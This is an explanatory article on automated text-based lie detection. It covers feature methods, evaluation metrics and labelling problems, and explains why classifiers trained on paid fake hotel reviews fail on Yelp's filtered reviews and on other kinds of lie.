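# Text-based lie classifiers and their failure on new topics, datasets and kinds of lie

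## How a text-based lie classifier is built and scored

A text-based lie classifier is a program that labels a written or transcribed statement as truthful or deceptive. Psychologists and computer scientists have built such programs since the early 2000s, mostly for online reviews, opinion essays, court testimony and the chat of online games. A classifier can label almost 90 per cent of one collection of fake reviews correctly and do little better than chance on another. Both results can be valid because they depend on how researchers build the classifier and what they count as a correct answer.

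Deception here means saying something to make another person believe what the speaker believes to be false. This closely follows the psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition, which Fitzpatrick, Bachenko and Fornaciari adopt in their 2015 textbook *Automatic Detection of Verbal Deception*. The definition includes failed attempts but excludes actors and conjurors, whose audiences know they are watching a performance.

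A lie differs from an error in what the speaker believes. Suppose a hotel pool closes at ten, and two guests write the same sentence saying it stays open all night. One is mistaken because the receptionist told them so, while the other knows the closing time and is lying to lure people in. No program could tell which guest is lying from that sentence alone. A classifier has to rely instead on a tendency for people who are lying to choose and arrange their words differently across a whole statement.

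### From words to numbers

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of this work, covering 289 reports and 6,136 models. Researchers usually start by collecting statements and ground truth, the evidence they use to label each statement truthful or deceptive. They then turn each statement into a list of numbers, train a classifier on those lists, and use it to label statements.

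This invented hotel review of twenty words illustrates the second step: "My husband and I loved this hotel. The room was small, but the staff were wonderful and breakfast was great."

The simplest method is to count words. An n-gram is a sequence of one or more consecutive words, so "husband" is a one-word n-gram and "my husband" is a two-word n-gram. The review becomes a list of counts, with two each for "the", "and" and "was", one each for fourteen other words, and zero for every other word in the dataset. Also counting two-word n-grams preserves a little of the word order. N-grams also preserve the subject matter, since "breakfast" is counted just as "but" is.

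The program LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) looks up each word in a dictionary sorted into psychological and grammatical categories and reports each category as a percentage of the text. In the invented review, 10 per cent of the words are first-person singular pronouns ("my" and "I"), 15 per cent are positive emotion words ("loved", "wonderful" and "great"), and 5 per cent are "exclusive" words ("but"), which separate what belongs in a story from what does not. The program ignores context, so "I was not happy" still adds to positive emotion. In *Lying Words* (2003), an early and much-cited use of LIWC on lies, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues dropped categories tied to content, such as words about death or religion. They kept 29 measures, hoping to capture a style of lying that would not depend on the topic.

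Embeddings, a newer representation, are lists of several hundred numbers that a neural network trained on a great deal of text assigns to words or passages. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. "We adored the place" and "I loved this hotel" share no words, so their n-gram counts don't overlap, but their embeddings are close together. However, no single number in an embedding has a meaning a person can name, so it can't be checked against a theory the way a LIWC percentage can.

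### Training

Training finds a rule that turns those numbers into a label. Early work often used a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each feature's value by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant. The label depends on whether the total is above or below zero. Each text is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and training finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the truthful points and the deceptive ones.

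In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) trained such a machine on hotel reviews. "My", "I" and "husband" were among the strongest signs of a fake review, and "small" was among the strongest signs of a genuine one. With made-up weights that follow this pattern (−0.3 for "my", −0.1 for "I", −0.2 for "husband", +0.4 for "small", zero for the rest and for the constant), the invented review totals −0.2 and is labelled deceptive. If its author had travelled alone and begun with "I loved this hotel", the total would be +0.3 and the review would be labelled truthful. No part of the sum measures whether anyone stayed at the hotel. The weights reflect which words went with which label in the training data, for whatever reason.

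Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on general English text, such as Google's BERT, and trains it further on labelled examples of one task. Researchers feed in the raw text of each review and adjust the model's weights to make its outputs match the labels, so they don't have to choose features by hand. Prompting requires no further training. The researcher describes the task to a large language model in words and asks it to classify the text.

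Newer, more complex methods have improved accuracy surprisingly little. When Loconte and colleagues statistically pooled results from 3,653 models, embeddings were 1.5 percentage points more accurate than LIWC-style features, and fine-tuned and similar transformer models were 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted, were about a point less accurate than the simple models. The exact gaps deserve little weight because they come from comparing different studies, and the choice of features goes along with the choice of model. Still, a large advantage for the newer methods would be hard to reconcile with these results.

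### Testing on texts the classifier has not seen

A rule fitted to a set of texts will look good on those same texts. Given a few dozen statements and a long list of possible cues, some combination of cues will separate the lies from the truths by luck. *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection* (Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere, 2019) found that 81 per cent of recent accuracy studies in legal psychology had scored their methods on the same data used to fit them. Its simulations showed that, in small samples, this could make a worthless test look valid.

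To avoid scoring a classifier on its own training data, researchers can set aside a random part of the dataset, train on the rest and score the classifier only on the part they set aside. This is called hold-out testing. Cross-validation repeats the process so that every text is used for both training and testing. Researchers divide the data into, say, five parts, called folds, train on four and test on the fifth, then rotate until each fold has been the test set once, and average the scores. Machine-learning researchers rarely score a model on its own training data. Fewer than one in 200 of the models in the review by Loconte and colleagues were scored that way.

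Ott and colleagues tested their classifier more carefully than most. Their 800 reviews covered 20 Chicago hotels, and they kept all the reviews of a hotel in the same fold, so the classifier was always tested on hotels it had not been trained on and could not succeed by memorising details of particular hotels. But in every fold, the fake reviews came from online workers paid to write them, and the genuine ones came from the travel site TripAdvisor. The classifier could therefore raise its score in all five folds by learning any habit that distinguished the workers from TripAdvisor's users, even one unrelated to lying.

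Hold-out testing and cross-validation measure in-domain accuracy, the share of correct labels on unseen texts from the same dataset. They guard against a lucky choice of test texts, but they cannot show whether the classifier would work on reviews that somebody else collected in another way, let alone on testimony. *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, a study of true and invented weekend plans, also argues that a model's real performance shows only on newly collected data, and that most machine-learning work on lies does not include such a test. Loconte and colleagues found that researchers had tested just under 24 per cent of models on a separate dataset.

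### Reading the scores

Researchers report results in several measures, and the same classifier can score well on one and badly on another. The counts below come from a study by Newman and colleagues, except for the last row, which adds an imaginary classifier that calls every statement deceptive. In the study, 200 students each gave a true and a false account of their views on abortion, which made 400 statements. A LIWC-based equation labelled each statement, and a panel of seven to nine human readers labelled it by majority vote.

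| | Lies labelled deceptive | Lies labelled truthful | Truths labelled deceptive | Truths labelled truthful | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC equation | 135 | 65 | 69 | 131 | 66.5% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Human readers | 59 | 141 | 53 | 147 | 51.5% | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| "Deceptive" every time | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

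Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, which for the equation is (135 + 131) / 400. Precision for the deceptive class is the share of texts labelled deceptive that are lies, or 135 out of 204. Recall is the share of lies that the classifier labels deceptive, or 135 out of 200. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either of them is low.

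The equation and the constant guess have the same F1 to two decimal places, although only the equation carries any information about who is lying. The constant guess labels every text deceptive, so its recall is 1 and its precision on balanced data is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. A classifier can therefore get an F1 of 0.67 for the deceptive class on balanced data while ignoring the text, and a published F1 of 0.70 is much less impressive than an accuracy of 70 per cent. If a share p of the texts is deceptive, the constant guess scores 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.89 when four texts in five are lies. Averaging the F1 of both classes separates the two, because the constant guess scores zero on the truthful class and its average drops to 0.33, while the equation's average stays at 0.67.

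Accuracy can be misleading when the classes are unequal. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when nine in ten texts belong to one class, the average published model labels 83.6 per cent of texts correctly. A classifier that always chose the larger class would label 90 per cent correctly.

Precision depends on how common lies are. Suppose the equation kept its hit rate and false-alarm rate on a website where one review in twenty is fake. Out of 1,000 reviews, it would flag about 34 of the 50 fakes and about 328 honest reviews, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Research datasets are often half lies by design, so their precision figures are a poor guide to precision in a setting where most people tell the truth.

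Most classifiers give each text a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as deceptive. Another measure, AUC, doesn't depend on that choice. It is the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible cut-off, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen truth. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The counts above give only one point on each curve. Joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives an area of about 0.67 for the equation, 0.52 for the human readers and exactly 0.5 for the constant guess, so the equation and the constant guess do differ on this measure.

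The equation's 66.5 per cent accuracy is slightly inflated, because Newman and colleagues had fitted the equation to texts from all five of their studies, including these 400 statements. When they fitted an equation to four studies and tested it on the fifth, accuracy was 59, 59 and 67 per cent for the three abortion studies.

### What people manage, and why words might help

Human accuracy is a low baseline for lie detection, whereas in most language tasks it is the standard that programs try to reach. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, none of whom had special training or aids. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, and researchers call this tendency to judge statements truthful, whether or not they are, truth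 bias. Fewer than one group of judges in seven averaged above 60 per cent.

The figure is probably a fair baseline for reading too, although most of those judges watched or listened to strangers talking for about a minute. In the experiments that compared media directly, Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between judging from a transcript and judging from sound or from video with sound. The scores of people who judged written text are consistent with this. Readers in the abortion study scored just under 52 per cent, and the three students who judged a sample of the hotel reviews for Ott and colleagues scored between 53 and 62 per cent.

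Loconte and colleagues report a pooled accuracy of 74.4 per cent for automated classifiers, compared with 54 per cent for human judges. The comparison favours the classifier, which has usually trained on hundreds of labelled examples from the same batch as the test texts, while the human judges have had no such training.

Psychologists had reasons to expect lying to affect word choice. Liars may avoid "I" and "my" because they want to distance themselves from the statement, or because they have no experience of their own to report. Guilt or tension may lead them to use more negative words. Inventing a plausible story also takes attention, so Newman and colleagues predicted that liars would tell simpler stories, with fewer words like "but" and "except" and more plain verbs of motion. According to the theory of reality monitoring, memories of real events contain more sights, sounds and spatial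 detail than memories of imagined ones, so a made-up account should have fewer of these details.

The evidence weakly supports these ideas. Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, in *Are computers effective lie detectors?* (2015), combined 44 studies that had used software to measure 79 cues. Liars showed more signs of mental effort, more negative emotion and more distancing, and used fewer words for sensations, but they did not sound less certain. The overall effect was small and varied with the kind of event, the liar's motivation and several other conditions. According to Fitzpatrick and colleagues, DePaulo has argued that most everyday lies are practised and involve little effort or guilt. If so, the wording of these lies may contain few signs of deception.

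The pronoun "I" is an inconsistent cue to lying. Newman and colleagues discuss an earlier review that combined 12 estimates of whether liars refer to themselves less. The estimates included large effects in both directions and averaged to no effect. Newman and colleagues attributed this to inconsistent ways of counting, and in their own data liars did use "I" less. In the hotel reviews of Ott and colleagues, the fake reviews used "I" more and expressed more positive emotion, perhaps because people pretending to have been guests were stressing their own presence to sound believable. The words "my" and "I" make up a tenth of the invented review, and they would make it look more truthful by Newman's finding but less truthful by Ott's.

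## How researchers decide which texts are lies

For most text classification tasks, researchers pay people to read and label the texts. If several readers agree that a film review is favourable, that is enough to label it favourable. This does not work for lies, because readers are barely better than chance at spotting them. The judges in the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled would have mislabelled 46 per cent of a dataset. Taking a vote does not fix this, and the panels that voted on the abortion statements for Newman and colleagues did no better, perhaps because readers share the same mistaken ideas of how liars sound.

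*A Tangled Web* (Salvetti, Lowe and Martin, 2016) points out that a deceptive statement can happen to be true, because deception depends on what the writer believes. A guest who thinks the hotel pool closes at night but writes that it is open all night is lying, even if the hotel has since begun keeping it open, and checking the hours would not expose the lie.

Researchers therefore usually label a text by how it was produced. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) gathers 14 public English datasets of truthful and deceptive text, which together use many of the sources below.

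| Source of the label | What it records | Who could be mislabelled, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to lie or tell the truth | The task a participant received | People told to lie who write what they believe because it is easier; people told to be truthful who embellish |
| A known event, such as a staged errand | Whether the account matches what happened | Honest people who misremember; liars whose account is mostly true |
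| A platform's filter, such as Yelp's | Whether the platform's software found a review suspicious | Honest customers whose accounts look odd; careful fakers |
| A verdict | What a court decided about a case | Defendants the court got wrong; guilty people on the points where they told the truth |
| A role in a game | Which side the rules put a player on | Players on the deceptive side whenever they say something true; players on the honest side who bluff |
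| The sender's own report | What the sender says they intended | Senders who forget, feel embarrassed or don't count a half-truth as a lie |
| An outside reader's impression | Whether the text sounded deceptive to someone | Convincing liars; honest people who sound evasive |

Some labels describe a person more than a statement. Velutharambath and Klinger include a dataset from Mafia, an online game in which players receive honest or deceptive roles at random. Each document contains everything one player wrote in a game, on average about 4,700 words and punctuation marks, and is labeled by that player's role. A player with a deceptive role has to lie about the role but can also say plenty of true things.

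Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, argue that a classifier trained on the decisions of a platform's filter can at best reproduce the filter. Such a classifier is useful for studying how a platform screens reviews, but it can't show what lies look like. Labels based on readers' impressions have the same problem, yet Loconte and colleagues found studies that took their labels from crowd workers, experts or research assistants.

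Labels based on the sender's own report come closest to the definition of deception, because only the sender knows what they believed. The DeFaBel corpora, for example, label an argument deceptive if it contradicts what its writer believes. But researchers who rely on self-reports have to trust people to be truthful about whether they lied.

### Certainty and realism

Researchers can be more certain which statements are lies when they stage the events being described. In *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information* (2019), 144 students each opened a sealed envelope that assigned them two errands, one or none. One errand was to photograph a campus café for a flyer. The other was to wait at a bus stop for a woman who, unknown to the students, did not exist. Every student then described both errands to an interviewer as if they had done them. The interviewer did not know who had done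 what, but the researchers did, so they could label each half of each transcript as truthful or deceptive.

Assigning the lies gives researchers this certainty but makes the lies less realistic. The students were following instructions in a letter, and the errand they lied about didn't matter to them. If the interviewer didn't believe them, they expected to spend twenty more minutes writing and to miss a €50 raffle. A defendant or a dishonest hotel owner chooses whether to lie, picks a lie that seems likely to work, and may have a great deal to lose. Salvetti and colleagues think the mental strain of a real interrogation must change the signs of deception. In real cases, though, researchers usually have to infer who lied.

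Loconte and colleagues rank labels by how much a researcher has to take on trust, starting with the least. Labels based on checkable events come first, though only about one report in eight used them. Instructions to lie or tell the truth come second, followed by plausible stand-ins such as verdicts, then weak ones such as readers' impressions. After adjusting for other differences between studies, they estimate classifier accuracy at 82 per cent with checkable labels, 88 per cent with instructed ones and 77 per cent with plausible stand-ins. They suggest that instructions may separate truths from lies more cleanly, and that the lower accuracy with stand-ins is consistent with more of those labels being wrong.

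The statistical model is not strong evidence for these gaps of five or six points, because it also gives an accuracy of 13 per cent for the weakest labels, far worse than tossing a coin. Loconte and colleagues warn that nearly all of those labels came from material found online, so the model could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the source.

### Lies and fabrications in the Boulder corpus

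Instructions also determine what kind of deception a dataset contains. Salvetti and colleagues built the Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus from reviews of hotels and electronic goods written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They distinguish a lie, a false opinion about a product the writer knows, from a fabrication, an invented review of a product the writer doesn't know. The opinion in a fabrication may be right by luck, but the writer is still pretending to know the product.

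In a pilot, researchers asked workers to think of a hotel they disliked and praise it. The results made the researchers suspect that many of these "lies" were honest reviews of hotels the workers had liked, since the truth is easier to write. They changed the task so that each worker first wrote a truthful review of a product, giving its web address, and then wrote a second review of it expressing the opposite opinion. Other workers received some of those addresses, confirmed that they did not know the product, and invented positive and negative reviews of it.

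Salvetti and colleagues then removed copied text and had other workers rate every review for sentiment, quality and truthfulness, with ten judges for each question. The final corpus has 1,492 reviews, of which 451 are truths, 439 are lies and 602 are fabrications. The judges' ratings were "truthful" 68 per cent of the time, and the judges were right 51 per cent of the time on truths and lies. Salvetti and colleagues take the 51 per cent result as a sign that the corpus is valid, because people generally fail at detecting lies. The result is weak support, since judges would also score about 50 per cent if the labels were random.

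They also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how strongly each word in a text favours one label over the other. They gave it two groups of reviews at a time, with equal numbers from each, and scored it by five-fold cross-validation.

| Groups to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Electronics and hotels | 99.7% |
| Positive and negative reviews | 90.9% |
| Truths and fabrications | 63.6% |
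| Truths and fabrications, hotels only | 67.2% |
| Lies and fabrications | 56.8% |
| Lies and fabrications, hotels only | 65.1% |
| Truths and lies | 42.7% |
| Truths and lies, electronics only | 39.1% |
| Truths and lies, positive reviews only | 53.7% |
| Truths and lies, negative reviews only | 66.3% |

The classifier separated truths from fabrications only weakly, and it did not separate truths from lies at all over the whole corpus. A second version of naive Bayes scored 60.6 and 51.1 per cent on the same two comparisons. The classifier reached 88 per cent on the hotel reviews of Ott and colleagues, so it was not the cause of the low scores.

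For hotels, the classifier told lies from fabrications almost as well as it told truths from fabrications. Lies and fabrications are both deceptive, so it was probably detecting whether the writer knew the hotel. Salvetti and colleagues similarly suggest that people who have used a product write with more knowledge and feeling. The identity of the writers may also have helped, since some workers wrote several fabrications of the same type, in one case nine.

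The accuracy of 42.7 per cent in telling truths from lies is too far below 50 to be chance with nearly 900 reviews. It probably arose because each worker wrote a truth and a lie about the same product, so the two reviews share the product's name and the worker's habits. If the truth is in the training set and the lie is in the test set, the classifier has learned to associate those shared words with the wrong answer. Keeping each pair in the same fold would have avoided this.

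The 66.3 per cent for negative reviews is harder to reconcile with Salvetti and colleagues' conclusion that truths and lies become indistinguishable once other differences are controlled. Real complaints may well differ from invented ones, but the classifier may instead have been separating bad products from good ones, because the truthful complaints were about products their writers disliked and the false ones were about products their writers liked. Neither explanation can be ruled out from this corpus, and counting single words is a crude test.

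Velutharambath and Klinger count both lies and fabrications as deceptive, which should give 451 truthful reviews and 1,041 deceptive ones. Their description of the corpus matches these counts, but their table of dataset sizes swaps the two numbers, so anyone reusing the corpus should check which label is which.

### False details in mostly true accounts

The workers in the Boulder study had to reverse a whole opinion, but people who are free to choose often keep most of a true story and change only the part that matters. Researchers call the false details embedded lies. Leins, Fisher and Ross (2013, *Exploring Liars' Strategies for Creating Deceptive Reports*) asked people to describe a true event and then lie about it however they liked. In two small studies, of 35 and 22 people, 67 and 86 per cent respectively chose to report something else they had experienced. Someone hiding where they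 were on Tuesday evening might describe what they did on Monday. Most of the details came from real experiences, often recent and routine ones.

*A Scoping Review of the Literature on Embedded Truths and Lies* (Cacuci and Visu-Petra, 2026) found 32 studies in which participants said they had mixed truth and lies without being told to. *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information* cites a mock-crime study in which more than half of 44 liars said that over 20 per cent of their statement was true. Such mixing is a problem for the theory that invented accounts contain fewer sights, sounds and places, because liars who draw on real memories can include real ones. In the errand experiment, an exploratory analysis found that students' lies about one errand were more detailed when they were telling the truth about the other.

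Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, measured how much of a lie is false. They had 1,042 people write a true account of an event in their lives and a version altered to gain some advantage, then mark the false parts. One participant had been in a car accident and was told to exaggerate the damage. Both versions include a dog, the participant's mother in the passenger seat and an elderly driver who ignored a stop sign, but in the false one the mother's leg is badly hurt.

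On average, participants marked five lies per text, making up 32 per cent of its words. They based 46 per cent of these lies directly or indirectly on their own past, and 34 per cent on imagination alone. The 32 per cent figure is partly due to the instructions, which told people to alter the event rather than make up a new one. Even so, a single label for a whole text can be imprecise. A classifier trained on these accounts learns from texts labelled "deceptive" in which about two-thirds of the words are truthful.

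The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's language model Llama 3, labelled 64 per cent of the texts correctly. Loconte and Kleinberg also tested a model whose accuracy fell from 79 per cent on the three datasets used to fine-tune it to 56 per cent on these texts. It recognised 76 per cent of the truths but only 35 per cent of the lies. They attribute the drop to the kind of lie, because the model recognised truths nearly as well as before. This evidence is not decisive, because the model also labelled 65 per cent of the lies truthful and may simply have favoured that label on unfamiliar texts.

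Texts labelled truthful can also contain falsehoods. Loconte and Kleinberg describe a study by Markowitz in which people wrote about their friends and marked what was false. Falsehoods made up about 37 per cent of the deceptive texts and 29 per cent of the supposedly truthful ones. Loconte and Kleinberg suspect that the second figure results from the study's design. If it is even roughly right, the deceptive texts contained only slightly more falsehood than the truthful ones.

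### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the test labels is wrong. The classifier gets credit when it and the label are both right. It also gets credit when both are wrong, because with only two possible labels they then agree. If the classifier is no more likely to err on the mislabelled texts than on the others:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

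A classifier with a true accuracy of 90 per cent might be tested on 100 texts, 20 of them mislabelled. It gets 72 of the 80 correctly labelled texts right, and these are scored as correct. It also gets 18 of the mislabelled texts right, but these are scored as errors, while its 2 wrong answers match the wrong labels and are scored as correct. Its measured accuracy is therefore 74 per cent, and even a perfect classifier would score only 80 per cent on these texts.

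By this formula, label errors multiply a classifier's measured lead over chance (50 per cent) by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. If 20 per cent of labels are wrong, a 40-point lead is measured as 24 points, and a 10-point gap between two classifiers as 6. If the labels come from readers who are right 54 per cent of the time, a classifier that is 90 per cent accurate would score about 53 per cent.

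Researchers who test email spam filters face the same problem. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) found that users or outside judges mislabeled more emails than the best filters did, so errors in the labels could hide the filters' own errors.

The estimates by Loconte and colleagues give little support to the idea that lie classifiers are much more accurate than their pooled accuracy of 74 per cent suggests. If wrong labels were the main thing lowering scores, classifiers should score higher with checkable labels than with labels assigned by instruction, but the estimate for checkable labels is lower. Researchers could correct for label errors if they knew the error rate, e, but for lies they rarely know it.

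The formula fails when the classifier's mistakes are related to the label errors. Lam and Stork (2003) derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate for this case in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*. In the example above, the measured accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. It is 70 per cent if the classifier is right about every mislabelled text. That could happen if workers told to lie had written ordinary honest reviews, because a good classifier would recognise them as honest and be marked wrong. The measured accuracy is 90 per cent if all ten of the classifier's mistakes fall on mislabelled texts.

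Labels from a filter or from readers' impressions can inflate a classifier's score even more, because the classifier can learn the labeller's mistakes. If a platform's filter mislabels 20 per cent of reviews and a classifier copies it exactly, the classifier's measured accuracy is 100 per cent but its true accuracy is 80 per cent.

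## Fake reviews written to order and fake reviews caught by platforms

Researchers have collected fake reviews in two ways, which makes them a good test of how much the source of the labels matters. Some paid people to write fakes, so they knew every review was false, but the writers weren't trying to fool real customers. Others used filtered reviews, which a real website's system had hidden as suspicious, but some of these were probably honest. The method that reached almost 90 per cent accuracy with paid fakes reaches only about 68 per cent with filtered reviews, and a classifier trained on paid fakes does barely better than chance on filtered ones.

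### Four hundred fakes at a dollar each

Ott and colleagues paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one dollar each to write a fake review of one of the 20 most-reviewed Chicago hotels on TripAdvisor. They asked each worker to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, positive review that sounded like a customer's. Workers saw the hotel's name and website, had up to 30 minutes and could take part only once. On average they spent eight minutes and wrote 116 words. Nearly 12 per cent submitted within a minute, probably because they had started writing before accepting the task.

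For the truthful half, Ott and colleagues began with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They dropped reviews with fewer than five stars, non-English reviews, very short reviews and 1,607 reviews by first-time reviewers, whom they considered more likely to write fakes. From the remaining 2,124 they chose 20 per hotel, similar in length to the fakes. A classifier therefore could not tell the two halves apart by hotel, star rating or length. But nobody checked whether these 400 reviewers had stayed at the hotels, so their reviews are only assumed to be truthful.

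The researchers trained a linear support vector machine on several sets of features. Counts of parts of speech, such as nouns and pronouns, gave 73.0 per cent accuracy, and the 80 LIWC categories gave 76.8 per cent. Single words gave 88.4 per cent. Adding pairs of adjacent words raised this to 89.6 per cent, and adding LIWC as well gave the best result, 89.8 per cent. Of the three students who judged a sample of 160 reviews, only one did significantly better than chance. Another called fewer than 12 per cent of the reviews deceptive, although half of them were.

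Judging by the words with the largest weights, the fake reviews described the room less than the genuine ones and focused more on who went and why. The signs of a genuine review included "small", "location", "floor", "bathroom" and the dollar sign. The signs of a fake included "my", "I", "husband", "Chicago", "Hilton", "luxury", "spa", "business" and "vacation". Ott and colleagues connect this difference to reality monitoring and to evidence that liars find it hard to invent spatial detail.

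A simpler possible explanation is that the classifier detected the workers' ignorance of the hotel, as it probably did with the fabrications in the Boulder corpus. The workers had probably never visited the hotel but had its website in front of them, and a hotel's website is more likely to mention a luxury spa than a small bathroom.

In *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2013) repeated the exercise with hostile reviews, the kind a hotel might buy to damage a competitor, and found that n-gram classifiers again did far better than human judges. The method therefore did not depend on the fakes being positive, though these fakes were also written to order.

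### Applying the classifier to live websites

Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, applied a classifier trained on the paid fakes to about 28,000 five-star reviews of Chicago hotels on six websites. Nobody knew which of these reviews were fake. The researchers therefore estimated only the overall share of fakes, by correcting the share that the classifier flagged for its expected errors:

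share of fakes = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine reviews. If it flags 14 per cent of a site's reviews, the estimated share of fakes is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5 per cent. If it flags 8 per cent, the estimate is −2.5 per cent, which is impossible.

The real data often produced negative estimates of the share of fakes. Ott and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the false-alarm rate, perhaps because some of the "truthful" reviews they used to measure it were fake. A second model, which allowed for uncertainty about the error rates, estimated that about 6 per cent of reviews were fake on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and about 2 per cent on Hotels.com, which required a booking.

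These estimates assume that the classifier catches fake reviews on real sites as often as it catches the ones researchers paid people to write. Ott and colleagues warned that fakes obtained in other ways were likely to differ from theirs, but they had no labelled examples of such fakes to test this.

### The same method on Yelp

Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, published the reviews that its filter had hidden. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, collected reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. The filter had hidden about 14 per cent of these reviews, 802 for hotels and 8,368 for restaurants. The researchers drew an equal number of unfiltered reviews for each group and used the same kind of classifier and features as Ott and colleagues.

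On the Yelp reviews, n-grams gave between 64 and 68 per cent accuracy, and adding LIWC or grammatical features made almost no difference. To check their program, Mukherjee and colleagues ran it on the paid fakes and got 88.8 per cent. They then made the Yelp data more like the paid dataset by keeping only four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, which left 416 filtered reviews. Accuracy was still only 67.6 per cent, so neither the program nor the mix of ratings explains the gap between the two datasets.

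All these figures come from data split evenly between filtered and unfiltered reviews. With the natural split, the F1 for filtered reviews was about 0.32, and a classifier that labelled every review as filtered would have scored 0.25.

Mukherjee and colleagues next asked whether a website without a filter could train a classifier on paid fakes instead. They tried three combinations of training and test data, always using the 400 paid fakes as the deceptive examples. The ranges below cover single words and two-word sequences.

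| Genuine reviews used in training | Yelp reviews used for testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 from TripAdvisor | The same 20 hotels | 52.8–53.1% |
| 400 unfiltered Yelp reviews of the same hotels | Other reviews of the same 20 hotels | 54.5–54.9% |
| 400 unfiltered Yelp reviews of the same hotels | All the other hotels | 52.7–53.2% |

Training the classifier on genuine reviews from Yelp hardly helped, so having learned what genuine reviews look like on a different website does little to explain its failure. It also did poorly on hotels it had not been trained on, which means a site could not pay for fake reviews of a few hotels and use them to screen reviews of the rest. The precision and recall reported with these results imply accuracies of 54 to 58 per cent on balanced data, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all of them are poor.

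The classifier caught only 31 to 35 per cent of the filtered reviews, possibly because it had learned to tell paid workers from ordinary reviewers. Everyone in the test set was a Yelp user, so such a classifier would label most of the reviews genuine.

A recall this low would also mean that the estimates for the live websites were too low. If the classifier caught 35 per cent of the fake reviews on those sites instead of 90 per cent, and still wrongly flagged 10 per cent of genuine reviews, the denominator of the correction formula would shrink from 0.80 to 0.25, making every estimate 3.2 times as high.

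### Comparing the words in fake and genuine reviews

Mukherjee and colleagues considered two explanations for the low accuracy on Yelp. The filter's labels might contain many errors, or Yelp's fakers might write more like genuine customers than paid workers do. To investigate, they measured how much the vocabulary of fake and genuine reviews differed.

They first joined all the fake reviews into one long text and all the genuine reviews into another. For each text they estimated the probability of every word, adjusting the counts so that a word missing from one text still had a small probability there. They then calculated the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, where F(w) and N(w) are the probabilities of a word w in the fake and non-fake texts:

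KL(F‖N) = sum over all words of F(w) × log₂[F(w) / N(w)]

Suppose reviewers use only two words, "nice" and "room". Suppose also that "nice" makes up half of the words in the fake reviews and one-eighth in the genuine ones.

KL(F‖N) = ½ × log₂(4) + ½ × log₂(4/7) = 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60

KL(N‖F) = ⅛ × log₂(1/4) + ⅞ × log₂(7/4) = −0.25 + 0.71 = 0.46

A word that is common in the fake reviews (F) and rare in the genuine ones (N) adds a lot to KL(F‖N) but little to KL(N‖F). Comparing the two divergences shows whether the fake or the genuine reviews overuse particular words.

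The Jensen-Shannon divergence turns this into a single number. It compares each text with the average of the two, in which "nice" has a probability of 5/16 and "room" 11/16. The fakes are 0.11 from this average and the genuine reviews 0.14, and the divergence is the mean of these distances, 0.12. It is 0 if each word is equally frequent in both texts and 1 if the texts have no words in common.

| Reviews compared | KL(F‖N) | KL(N‖F) | Jensen-Shannon |
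|---|---|---|---|
| Paid fakes and TripAdvisor reviews | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.274 |
| Yelp hotels | 2.23 | 0.39 | 0.118 |
| Yelp restaurants | 1.23 | 0.20 | 0.096 |
| Yelp hotels, 4–5 stars | 2.06 | 0.93 | 0.125 |
| Yelp restaurants, 4–5 stars | 1.61 | 0.56 | 0.105 |

The paid fakes differ from genuine reviews more than twice as much as the filtered reviews do, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the paid dataset, fake and genuine reviews each overuse many words relative to the other, and the KL divergence is nearly equal in both directions. On Yelp, 200 words account for 70 to 75 per cent of the gap between the two directions, and filtered reviews overuse most of these words, such as "us", "price", "nice" and "deal" in the hotel reviews.

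Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the paid workers wrote poor fakes because they knew little about the hotels and had little to gain. They think the people who faked reviews on Yelp imitated genuine reviews well but overused a few words.

However, wrong labels would also make the divergence small. If many filtered reviews were honest, the word frequencies of the "fake" text would be closer to those of the other text. The overused words do show that the filter's choices are related to wording, but honest reviews filtered by mistake could also overuse certain words.

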